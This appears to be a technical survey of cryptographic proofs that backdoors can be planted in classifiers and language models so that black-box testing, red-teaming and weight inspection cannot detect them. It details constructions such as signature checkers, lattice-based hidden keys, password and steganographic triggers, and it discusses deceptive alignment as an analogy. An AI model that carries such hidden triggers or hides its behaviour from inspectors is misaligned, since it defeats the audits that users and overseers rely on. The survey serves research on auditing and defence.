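# Cryptographic limits on worst-case guarantees for AI alignment

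## What does a worst-case guarantee promise, and what can cryptography say about it?

A worst-case guarantee about an AI system is a claim that holds for every input, or against every adversary, in a stated class. For example, a developer might claim that no question, however worded, will get a chatbot to give instructions for making a nerve agent. This requires much stronger proof than a claim about average behaviour, such as a report that the chatbot gave harmless answers to 99.9 per cent of a sample of users' questions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have long wanted worst-case guarantees because one failure of a powerful system might do damage that many good answers would not offset.

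Cryptographers routinely work with worst-case guarantees. A bank's website, for example, relies on the claim that nobody can forge its credentials in a feasible amount of computing time. Since 2022, cryptographers and alignment theorists have applied the same methods to machine learning, and several of the results favour the attacker. They have proved that whoever trains a model can hide a behaviour in it that no efficient test can detect. In some settings, no efficient inspection of the model's internal numbers can detect it either.

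### Average behaviour and every input

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and decides whether to approve the loan. The bank tests it on held-out data, meaning applications that the bank kept back and that resemble those of its real customers. If the classifier decides 97 per cent of them correctly, the bank has good evidence that it will decide about 97 per cent of future applications correctly, so Snoogle would find it hard to lie about accuracy.

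Snoogle could still have built in a mechanism that approves any application with a particular slight alteration, say in the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change. Hardly any honest application contains the alteration by accident, so the mechanism leaves the measured accuracy unchanged. If one honest application in a billion contains it, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of including even one.

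The held-out test estimates the probability that the classifier's answer h(x) is wrong when x is drawn at random from a distribution D. A worst-case guarantee covers h(x) for every x in some set X, however unlikely x is under D. The bank cannot test every input. A form that fits into 100 bits, enough for about a dozen letters, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, and testing them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years.

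Large AI systems have the same gap. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of alignment, said in his talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024) that current training methods are good at optimising average performance on the kind of input they train on, but give no good worst-case guarantees. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that the usual way to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe is to look for inputs that cause one, and that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

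*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that people in AI safety assume the worst for several distinct reasons and often conflate them. One reason is that there is a literal adversary. Snoogle will choose the rare input on purpose, so its rarity among honest customers doesn't protect the bank. Another is that a single failure would be intolerable, so a system may need very strong assurance even without an adversary. In that case, the rate at which bad inputs arise naturally does matter, and a trustworthy estimate that the rate is tiny might be enough.

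### Backdoors, triggers and access

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain rare inputs, called triggers, and normally on the rest. In Hilton's example, the trigger for a language model might be a secret password.

The formal definitions differ in how much power they give the attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first replaces honest training and returns a classifier together with a secret key. The second takes an input and the key, and returns a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. Snoogle can therefore use its key for any customer who pays. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) requires the backdoor to work on only one trigger. In its definition, an original function f and a backdoored function f* disagree with probability at most ε on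 inputs drawn from the distribution D, but disagree on the trigger x*.

An inspector's access to the model limits what they can find. With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, as a bank would if the classifier ran on Snoogle's servers. With white-box access, the inspector has the full description of the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Much of the security literature uses these terms for the attacker's powers, but here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues, they describe the inspector's.

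Alignment researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it is in training, and badly when it sees that it is not. Such a model would resemble one with a backdoor whose triggers are signs that training is over. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* develops this comparison, while acknowledging that ordinary training, rather than an adversary, would have produced the model.

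### Four tools from cryptography and one from learning theory

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Anyone can multiply the primes 1,931 and 3,571 by hand in a minute or two. Someone given only the product, 6,895,601, may have to try nearly 300 primes in turn to find its factors, and for a product of 600 digits no publicly known method finishes on an ordinary computer in a useful time. Most of modern cryptography requires, at a minimum, that one-way functions exist.

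A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. For example, a phone installs a software update only if the manufacturer's signature is valid. A forger who has collected thousands of signed updates still cannot sign a new one. Cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function. Goldwasser and colleagues make a backdoor by putting a signature checker inside a classifier.

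Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch 256 random bits into a million. It can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different strings, so its output is distributed very differently from a million coin tosses, but no feasible program can tell the two apart. A backdoor is undetectable if the models that contain it are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones, given the stated type of access (black-box or white-box).

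Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but its workings become unreadable. The proofs use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which has a narrower definition. If two programs are of equal size and give the same output on every input, such as one that computes (a+b)² and one that computes a²+2ab+b², no efficient algorithm can determine which of them an obfuscated program came from.

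In learning theory, a class of functions is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples, to any chosen accuracy, with high probability. Suppose that a bank approves every applicant above some secret income and refuses everyone else. An outsider who sees random decisions can guess that the cut-off is the lowest income yet approved, and about 460 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that this guess misjudges at most 1 per cent of applicants. A learnable rule is therefore hard to hide anything in, because outsiders can work it out from examples. But the PAC guarantee only limits the average error. The outsider's rule may still be wrong on 1 per cent of applicants, and these could include every input that matters to an attacker.

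### How a proof of undetectability works

Since nobody can refute every possible detector individually, including those not yet invented, cryptographers argue by reduction. They show how to convert any successful detector into a solution to a problem they believe is hard. One such proof has the following outline.

1. Pick a problem that researchers believe to be hard. Here it is to decide whether a long list of numbers is purely random or contains a faint pattern, which is useful only to someone who knows a secret.
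2. Design a dishonest training procedure that differs from the honest one in a single respect: it uses patterned numbers where the honest procedure uses random ones. The secret behind the pattern is the key to the backdoor.
3. Suppose that an efficient detector exists. Take a list of unknown origin, train a model with it, and run the detector on the model. If the list was random, the model is an honest one. If the list had the pattern, the model has the backdoor. Either way, the detector's verdict on the model is also a verdict on the list.
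4. Training the model took only polynomial time, so the whole procedure is an efficient solution to the hard problem. If the problem has no efficient solution, the detector cannot exist.

The proof works for a weak detector as well as a strong one. If a detector flags 60 per cent of backdoored models and 50 per cent of honest ones, the same ten-point gap carries over to the problem about lists. Anyone who could repeat the experiment with fresh lists from the same source would soon be nearly certain of the answer. The proof therefore rules out every gap that is not negligible. Negligibility is defined in terms of the security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the key. A gap is negligible if it is smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n once n is large enough.

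The conclusion is itself a worst-case claim, and it favours the attacker, because every efficient detector fails against this way of planting a backdoor. Other backdoors may not be so well hidden. For instance, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot install a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct from labelled examples.

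A detector is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A detector that needs 2ⁿ steps may well exist, and for small n somebody could run it. One that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, though it would be too slow to use. The theorem therefore describes a trend as n grows. To apply it to a particular network, one has to work out how long the best known attack on the underlying problem would take at that network's n. The theorem also covers only detectors with the access it specifies. Christiano and colleagues note that, in their own impossibility proof, a defender who held the attacker's original key could spot the trigger easily.

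Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. A proof would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because, as Impagliazzo explains in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, a problem can have no efficient algorithm for its worst instances and still be easy on most of them. A key is a randomly chosen instance, so cryptography needs problems that are hard on average. One of the two white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues is secure if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard only in the worst case. The other needs a different problem, planted clique, to be hard on average.

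These gaps make the theorems conditional, but cryptographers already rely on the hardness of the same lattice problems to defend against future quantum computers. A general, efficient detector for the lattice-based backdoor would also break those defences.

Undecidability is a different obstacle, since it concerns whether a procedure ever finishes, not how fast it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no mechanically checkable rulebook can certify every safe program, even with unlimited time. By contrast, an inspector with unlimited time could list a loan classifier's answer to every possible application.

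### Five questions an inspector can ask

The bank wants to avoid approving bad loans, and finding out whether its classifier has a backdoor is only one way to do that. After their impossibility proofs, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralise a backdoor during training, after training and when the classifier is used. The bank can ask five questions, and a proof that one of them cannot be answered efficiently does not by itself settle the others.

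1. *Does this model have a backdoor?* The bank has the classifier and no suspicious application to go with it. This is static detection, and undetectable backdoors defeat it by definition.
2. *Is this input a trigger?* The bank has the classifier and one particular application, and must decide whether to trust the answer in that case. This is run-time detection. Christiano and colleagues chose to study it because static detection was already known to fail. A bank that could do it would never need to find out whether Snoogle was crooked, as long as it stopped each doctored application on arrival.
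3. *Can the bank make the model safe anyway?* Mitigation means making the answers safe without deciding whether there is a backdoor. The bank might add random noise to each application many times over and average the classifier's answers, so that a small alteration washes out. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method and find that it depends on knowing how large the attacker's alterations can be. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for larger ones.
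4. *Was the training honest?* The bank could demand a proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, a procedure known as verifiable training. Such a proof has to cover the random numbers used in training as well, because in the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues they are the only thing that the attacker tampers with.
5. *Is this output right?* The bank can leave the classifier alone and check its decisions, for example by having a loan officer work out whether each approved customer's income covers the repayments. The origin of the model then hardly matters. What matters is whether the bank has a standard of correctness that it can apply to a single decision, and whether applying it costs less than making the decision without the classifier.

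## Can testing a model's behaviour reveal a planted backdoor?

A bank that can only send applications to Snoogle's classifier and read the decisions cannot find a well-made backdoor, however cleverly it chooses the applications. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for every training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist. They thought their attack, which puts a signature checker inside a classifier, might be simple enough to use in practice.

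### The definition

The label +1 means a loan is approved, and −1 means it is refused. Honest training is an algorithm, Train, that takes random examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h. The attacker has two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate.

- Backdoor takes examples from the same distribution D and returns a classifier h* and a key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x* within a fixed distance of x such that h*(x*) = −h*(x). This has to work for every x in a stated set.

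The pair is undetectable with respect to Train if h and h* are computationally indistinguishable, whatever D is. In the black-box case, this means that for every efficient tester A, which prints 1 if it considers a classifier suspicious, the difference

|Pr[A prints 1 when testing h] − Pr[A prints 1 when testing h*]|

is negligible in the security parameter n. A tester that raises the alarm about every classifier therefore achieves nothing, because it also raises it about the honest ones. The definition also forces the attacker to be accurate. If Train produces classifiers that are right 97 per cent of the time and Backdoor produced worse ones, the bank could tell them apart by counting mistakes. For the same reason, triggers must be vanishingly rare in D.

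### A checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. The input is a list of numbers, and the attacker divides the positions into n groups. A small circuit, added to the network, counts the numbers in each group that are zero or above, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. It then compares the resulting n bits with a secret string v, which the attacker picked at random. The network gives its normal answer unless the two strings match, in which case it outputs the sign of one particular number in the input, which lets the attacker dictate the decision.

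For example, suppose there are four groups of three numbers and the secret is 1100. A customer's groups contain 2, 3, 0 and 1 numbers that are zero or above, so the circuit computes the parities 0101. The first and last bits differ from the secret, so the attacker flips the sign of one number in the first group and one in the last to make the strings match. In general, the attacker needs at most n flips, plus one to set the decision, and no number changes in size.

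An input chosen without knowledge of v matches v with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 16 in the example but about one in 3 × 10³⁸ if n is 128. Testing already fails against this version, because each application the bank sends yields one string of bits and so rules out at most one of the 2¹²⁸ candidates for v.

The checksum doesn't keep v secret, though. Anyone who can read the network's weights can find v there, and anyone who knows the groups can recover v from a single doctored application by counting signs, then doctor as many others as they like.

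### A signature in place of the checksum

A digital signature fixes the second fault and part of the first. Checking a signature requires only the public key, so the secret key never has to be in the network.

The input is now a string of bits in three parts, (w, y, σ). The first part, w, holds the main content of the application. The second, y, is a single bit, and the third, σ, is a block of n bits in places where a small change attracts no attention. The classifier works as follows:

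- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), then h*(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y;
- otherwise, h*(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ).

To sell an approval, Snoogle takes the customer's w, sets y to 0, signs the pair with its secret key and writes the signature into the last n bits. Because the signature is valid, the classifier returns (−1)⁰ = +1, regardless of the customer's income. The altered application differs from the original in at most n + 1 bits.

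The input must be large enough to hold the signature. Signatures in common use take up several hundred bits, so a 100-bit loan form could not carry one. A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels easily could, because the attacker would only have to alter the last bit of some of its 65,536 pixels.

Building the checker into a neural network is easy, because any logic circuit can be converted into a neural network of the same depth that computes the same function. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with certain lattice-based signatures the checker needs only four layers. It runs alongside the original network, so it adds no depth if that network already has at least four layers.

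The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then for every training algorithm Train there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Non-replicability means seeing used triggers does not help anyone without the key make new ones. The attacker doesn't need the training data, since they can attach the checker to a finished classifier.

The proof of undetectability is a short reduction. The classifiers h and h* agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester can tell them apart only by submitting an input that has one. Suppose some efficient tester does this with noticeable probability. A forger who has only the public key could then train h, attach the checker, run the tester on the result and examine each input it submits. With the same probability, one of those inputs would contain a valid signature, which the forger would have obtained without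 the secret key. A secure signature scheme rules this out, so no such tester exists.

The argument still works if the tester has the weights. The weights reveal the public key, but the forger had that from the start. So someone with the full description of h* still cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from h, even with a clean copy of h for comparison.

This is a stronger property than black-box undetectability, but it falls short of white-box undetectability because the checker may be visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it. An engineer who read the weights might recognise a signature checker and send the classifier back to Snoogle, even though they could not make it misbehave. Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights requires other constructions.

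### Random tests and clever ones

Suppose that triggers make up a fraction 2⁻¹²⁸ of all inputs. One random test has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁹ chance of hitting a trigger, and a trillion random tests have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance. In general, if triggers are a fraction ε of inputs, a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε random tests to hit one with probability 1 − η (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*). A 95 per cent chance in this example requires about 10³⁹ tests, which would take about 3 × 10²² years at a billion tests per second.

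Red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, don't search for rare failures purely at random. They often start from an input that nearly works, change it a little at a time, and keep the changes that move the output in the right direction. Automated attacks do much the same thing faster. This method fails against a signature checker because a signature with one wrong bit produces exactly the same output as one that is wrong throughout, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the signature closer to a valid one.

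Srivastava also analyses testers who choose each input based on all the previous answers. In his model the set of triggers is random, and the chance that m such queries hit any trigger is at most mε, so no strategy can beat the bound for m random guesses. This result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it only covers triggers that have no pattern. Valid signatures have a pattern, which a tester with unlimited time could exploit by trying every possible signature. The attacker therefore relies on the assumption that signatures are hard to forge, since a search that found triggers efficiently would also forge signatures.

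### Learning from used triggers

Suppose the bank catches a thousand doctored applications. It would want to know how to make another, if only to show a court what Snoogle has done.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two people who are each trying to produce two nearby inputs that the model h* labels differently. The first has only the model. The second can also ask the attacker to doctor inputs of her choice, as many as polynomial time allows, but she may not submit any of the doctored inputs she receives. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help improves her chances by no more than a negligible amount.

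The definition has to be comparative because many classifiers have adversarial examples even without a backdoor. These are inputs whose label flips after a slight change. Anyone can search for them, so a definition that required every such search to fail might be impossible to satisfy.

The signature backdoor passes the test. If the second person produced a new input with a valid signature, she would have forged that signature. (This step requires a "strongly" unforgeable scheme, in which a forger cannot make even a second signature for a message that already has one. Otherwise she could alter a signature she had received and present the result as new.) Anything else she finds must be an ordinary adversarial example, which she could have found without the attacker by generating her own pair of keys, putting her public key into a copy of the model and doctoring the inputs herself. *Cryptographic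 Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses essentially the same proof for inputs in which the signed message can be one specific feature.

For Snoogle this is commercially useful, since a customer who has bought a thousand approvals still can't start a rival service.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper did not analyse whether outsiders could find equally strong adversarial examples without the backdoor key. If the loan classifier already has many natural adversarial examples, a fraudster may not need Snoogle's help. This objection is much weaker when the honest classifier is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples. Snoogle can then deliver a classifier in which every input has a trigger nearby, and no efficient tester can tell it from the robust one. So black-box testing cannot certify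 that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is robust, even if robust classifiers exist and the supplier knows how to train them.

### Language models

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a simple backdoor in a small language model. The backdoor's creators train the model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and train the model to agree with the user instead. A successful backdoor of this kind makes the model agree on nearly every question that begins with the phrase, while accuracy on other questions stays at about 88 per cent. Ordinary conversation does not reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

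However, a phrase like this is only a password. A vocabulary of 50,000 words yields 2.5 billion two-word phrases, so trying them all would be slow but feasible, and anyone who sees the phrase used can reuse it.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues used cryptography to design what they called unelicitable backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A backdoor is unelicitable if nobody without the key can find an input that triggers it, even with access to the weights. This corresponds to the stronger property that signatures give to the backdoor in a classifier. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues construct the weights that check for the trigger directly, instead of training the model on poisoned examples. The guarantee covers only attempts to trigger the backdoor, so someone who reads the weights might still notice something strange.

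A backdoor's key is also harder to hide in text than in an image, because a sentence has nothing like the last digits of a pixel value, which an attacker can change unnoticed. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proposes steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. In its example, certain words in the prompt each carry one bit, with the normal spelling standing for 0 and a common typing error for 1. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It decodes the hidden bits in every prompt and answers with the malicious model if they satisfy a secret condition.

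Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They assume that a suitable steganographic code exists but do not build one, and they rely on obfuscation to conceal the second model. Their version for text checks for a fixed secret instead of a signature, so anyone who intercepted one trigger and could decode it could also use the backdoor. They leave non-replicability for language models as an open problem.

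An attacker who wants a cryptographically strong backdoor also has to get the checker into the model, and Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels rules out the easiest way to do so. Any training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is itself an algorithm that learns the rule, so anyone else with as many examples could run it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made reconstruction as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the defender nor the attacker did better than chance.

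Kaneko's theorem is of limited help to a tester because its defender starts with a representative set of labelled triggers. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide such a set. An attacker can still make triggers so rare that no tester ever finds one.

### What a clean test record supports

If the bank runs three million random tests and finds no failures, it has good evidence that the model fails on fewer than one application in a million. At a higher failure rate, the tests would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. But this holds only for applications from the same source as the tests, so it doesn't cover the ones Snoogle doctored.

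Suppose that triggers almost never occur in testing but make up a tenth of inputs in use, and that each causes a complete failure. Srivastava shows that for any method of estimating the failure rate in use from random tests, there is a model for which the estimate is off by an average of at least about 2.5 percentage points. He gives an innocent example of the same mismatch, a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and sold to someone in a snowy region. The manufacturer can solve that problem by testing in snow, but the bank cannot produce the signed applications it would need to test.

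Better statistics help more in the car example than in the bank example. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites several recent projects that use rare-event methods to estimate language model failure rates too low to measure by counting. Some study rare outcomes under a stated distribution of inputs, and others use the model's internal activations as a guide. A backdoor that checks for a valid signature produces no near misses, so it defeats any method that needs them to estimate how likely a real failure is.

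Red-teaming has the same limit, because it is also an efficient search without the key. If a red team fails to break a model, that is still evidence that others without a key will fail too, including nearly all the users who might try to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions. The theorem does not weaken that evidence. It also does not make a backdoor more likely in any particular model, since somebody must first have planted one. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that users of a model from an untrusted party must assume it may have a backdoor. A developer that trained its own model, and has good reason to trust everyone who could alter the weights, can learn more from the same tests than Snoogle's bank can, provided that ordinary training does not produce such triggers.

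## Can reading a model's weights reveal one?

An attacker can hide a backdoor from an engineer who reads the weights only if those weights look just like the ones honest training produces. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for two simple kinds of network. In both, honest training fills part of the network with random numbers, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that only seem random. These backdoors are white-box undetectable, even if the engineer also has the training data.

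### A key hidden in random numbers

The first construction uses Random Fourier Features, a training method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with a single hidden layer. Given an input x, which is a list of d numbers, the network computes m "features" and takes the sign of their weighted sum:

h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Honest training draws every entry of every gᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and every bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps these numbers fixed. It learns only the output weights wᵢ from the data, and it can use any method of fitting a linear classifier to do so.

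The attacker chooses a secret list k, the key, and draws each gᵢ in such a way that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. Each feature becomes

cos(2π(⟨g, x + k⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, k⟩) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

The last step works because 2π times a half-integer is an odd multiple of π, and shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign.

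For example, let k = (1, 2) and g = (0.3, 0.1), so that ⟨g, k⟩ = 0.5, and let b = 0. For the input x = (0.2, 0.4), the inner product ⟨g, x⟩ is 0.1 and the feature is cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. Adding the key k to x gives (1.2, 2.4), which raises the inner product to 0.6 and changes the feature to cos(1.2π) ≈ −0.81.

Since every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever the output weights are. The proof assumes that the sum is never so close to zero that the small deviations from exact half-integers could determine its sign. The backdoor would still work even if the bank insisted on fitting the output weights with a method designed to make classifiers robust.

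The key must also be small enough to escape notice, so Goldwasser and colleagues let it alter only a few of the input's entries. It might alter 256 pixels in an image of 65,536, for example. The drawback is that the difficulty of finding the key then comes from a problem in 256 dimensions instead of 65,536.

### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

Anyone who knows k can quickly find the backdoor by computing ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for every i. Without k, the numbers look normal. Each gᵢ can be plotted as a point in d-dimensional space. In a clean model the points form a round cloud, while in a backdoored model they form a stack of thin layers perpendicular to k, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers blur together when viewed from almost any other direction, and a high-dimensional space has far too many directions to try.

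The corresponding formal problem is Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d Gaussian numbers. Either every z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or every z follows the rule

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1).

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must determine which of the two cases holds. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, even the hardest.

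Keeping only the lists y whose z is close to 1/2 turns CLWE pairs into weights for the network. For those lists, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer, so each y can serve as one of the gᵢ, and γs is the key.

The rest of the proof is the reduction outlined in the first section, with the lists of unknown origin serving as the gᵢ. A working detector would therefore solve CLWE, and so the lattice problems too. This applies to existing detectors, including spectral methods, which look for directions in which data vary unusually.

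Snoogle tampers only with the random numbers, so nothing in a log of the training run would look wrong. Snoogle could even hand over the numbers for inspection.

### What the attacker gives up

A single use can expose this backdoor, whereas the signature backdoor stays secret even after a thousand uses. If the bank obtains one application both before and after doctoring, it can subtract one from the other to get k. It can then doctor any application. It can also prove that Snoogle cheated, because an honestly trained network would almost never have every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ close to a half-integer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

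The key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without it can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the same network than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The same search must also work on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. The bank would therefore have been vulnerable to adversarial examples even with an honest supplier.

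The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The honest gᵢ are again Gaussian. The backdoored ones vary slightly more than the honest ones along a secret sparse direction, meaning one that involves only a few coordinates. Pushing an input in that direction raises some of the units' outputs and changes the decision. Detecting the backdoor requires solving the sparse PCA problem, which is to decide whether a set of random vectors has excess variance along some unknown sparse direction.

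Researchers believe sparse PCA is hard because an efficient solution would also solve planted clique. In that problem, someone tosses a coin for each pair of points in a graph to decide whether to connect them, and may then secretly choose a group of points and connect them all to each other. The task is to tell from the graph whether they added such a group. No known efficient algorithm succeeds if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

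Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that the ReLU guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic one. A detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not necessarily fast enough to count as negligible in the cryptographic sense. An auditor who examined many models from one supplier might in principle be able to combine weak evidence from each.

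### Is detection "impossible"?

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. They proved something close to this for an inspector who can only query the model, since the signature backdoor works with every training procedure, but they proved much less for an inspector who reads the weights.

The white-box theorems cover two training methods, both of which generate one hidden layer of random weights and never adjust it. Most modern networks have many layers, and gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts all their weights in small steps that reduce the error. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive later gradient descent.

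The definition also compares the backdoored model with the output of one named training algorithm. A network with pancake-shaped weights is indistinguishable from an honestly trained Random Fourier Features network. If the bank had ordered a different kind of network, it would immediately see that it had the wrong one.

For Random Fourier Features, the honest distribution of the weights is a Gaussian, but nobody can write down the equivalent distribution for a large model trained by gradient descent. An auditor of such a model therefore can't tell whether an odd pattern in the weights is a backdoor or a harmless product of training. Undetectability is also harder to prove, because the attacker has to imitate a distribution that nobody can describe. Later constructions have tried to avoid this problem in several ways, and the strength of each result depends on what the backdoored model is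 compared with.

### Obfuscated honest models

Kalavasis and colleagues use a steganographic code for their language-model backdoor, and they also have a white-box construction for a broad class of neural networks. The white-box construction converts the network into a logic circuit, inserts the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. No efficient algorithm can then find the backdoor by reading the weights.

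However, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in this comparison must contain obfuscated circuits too. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that two obfuscated programs look alike, not that an obfuscated program looks like an ordinary one.

The theorem applies to an auditor who already accepts obfuscated models and wants to know which of them have backdoors. An auditor who expects ordinary weights could reject anything that looks obfuscated. She would turn away some harmless models, but few suppliers have a good reason to deliver an obfuscated classifier. Obfuscation also takes so much computation that Bogdanov and colleagues describe the constructions as far from practical.

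### Noise as camouflage

Many users download finished models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish one. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied an attacker who alters a harmless image classifier and offers it for download. The classifier's fully connected layers turn the network's description of an image into a decision. The attacker adds a faint pattern to these layers along secret, sparse directions and hides it under Gaussian noise.

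The pretrained weights are a fixed set of numbers, not a random draw, so Choudhary and colleagues created an honest distribution for comparison by adding Gaussian noise to the harmless classifier's weights. They prove that telling the backdoored model from this noisy one is at least as hard as sparse PCA. As with the 2022 ReLU construction, assuming this problem is hard implies only that a detector's advantage tends to zero, not that it is negligible.

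Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce weights with this noise added. Choudhary and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a good detector should not flag a harmless model. If the classifier separates its inputs by a sufficient margin, the noise changes none of its answers, so the noisy version is also harmless. A detector that doesn't flag the noisy version can't flag the backdoored version either, unless it can solve sparse PCA.

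This is a good argument against detectors meant to flag only backdoors. But an auditor can adopt a stricter rule and refuse any download whose weights have been changed without explanation. If the repository still has the original model, she can subtract its weights from those of the download to see whether somebody has changed them. She can apply this rule even though she can't tell whether the difference is pure noise or noise with a pattern in it. If only the attacker has the original, she can't make the comparison.

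Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and a small Vision Transformer. They used three image datasets, showing everyday objects, house numbers and traffic signs. On the everyday objects (CIFAR-10), the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 99.5 per cent of the time on the convolutional network, 93.5 per cent on ResNet-18 and 99.6 per cent on the Vision Transformer. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, the same as a detector that flags 56 per cent of the backdoored models and 44 per cent of the clean ones.

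Accuracy on normal images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. A user who knows how accurate the model should be could easily measure a drop of 8 points. If the noise alone leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, as the margin argument requires, the loss comes from the backdoor, and an auditor could tell the two versions apart by counting mistakes. The theorem describes what happens as the layers get wider, so it doesn't rule out such a difference in a particular network.

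### Directions that the network already has

Eggen and colleagues do not use the artificial noise. They observe that any network that distinguishes cats from dogs must represent the difference as a direction in its activation space. Their attack strengthens one such direction in a single layer near the output, and a matching trigger pushes an image of one class across the boundary into another. The final network has the same architecture as a clean one and differs only in the weights of the output layer.

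In this case, the auditor has to distinguish the delivered weights from whatever ordinary training would have produced, as real auditors do. Eggen and colleagues show that finding the backdoor amounts to a statistical test between two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no such test is feasible in practice, and they limit this claim to cases where the auditor has no clean model for comparison.

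The hardness of sparse PCA may not carry over. That problem is hard because the secret direction could be almost anything. Here the attacker takes it from the network's own classes, so an auditor with sample images could compute similar directions. With ten classes there are only 45 pairs to check. But she doesn't know how much an honest network's weights would vary along those directions. She might find out if she could train a few dozen honest networks of the same kind.

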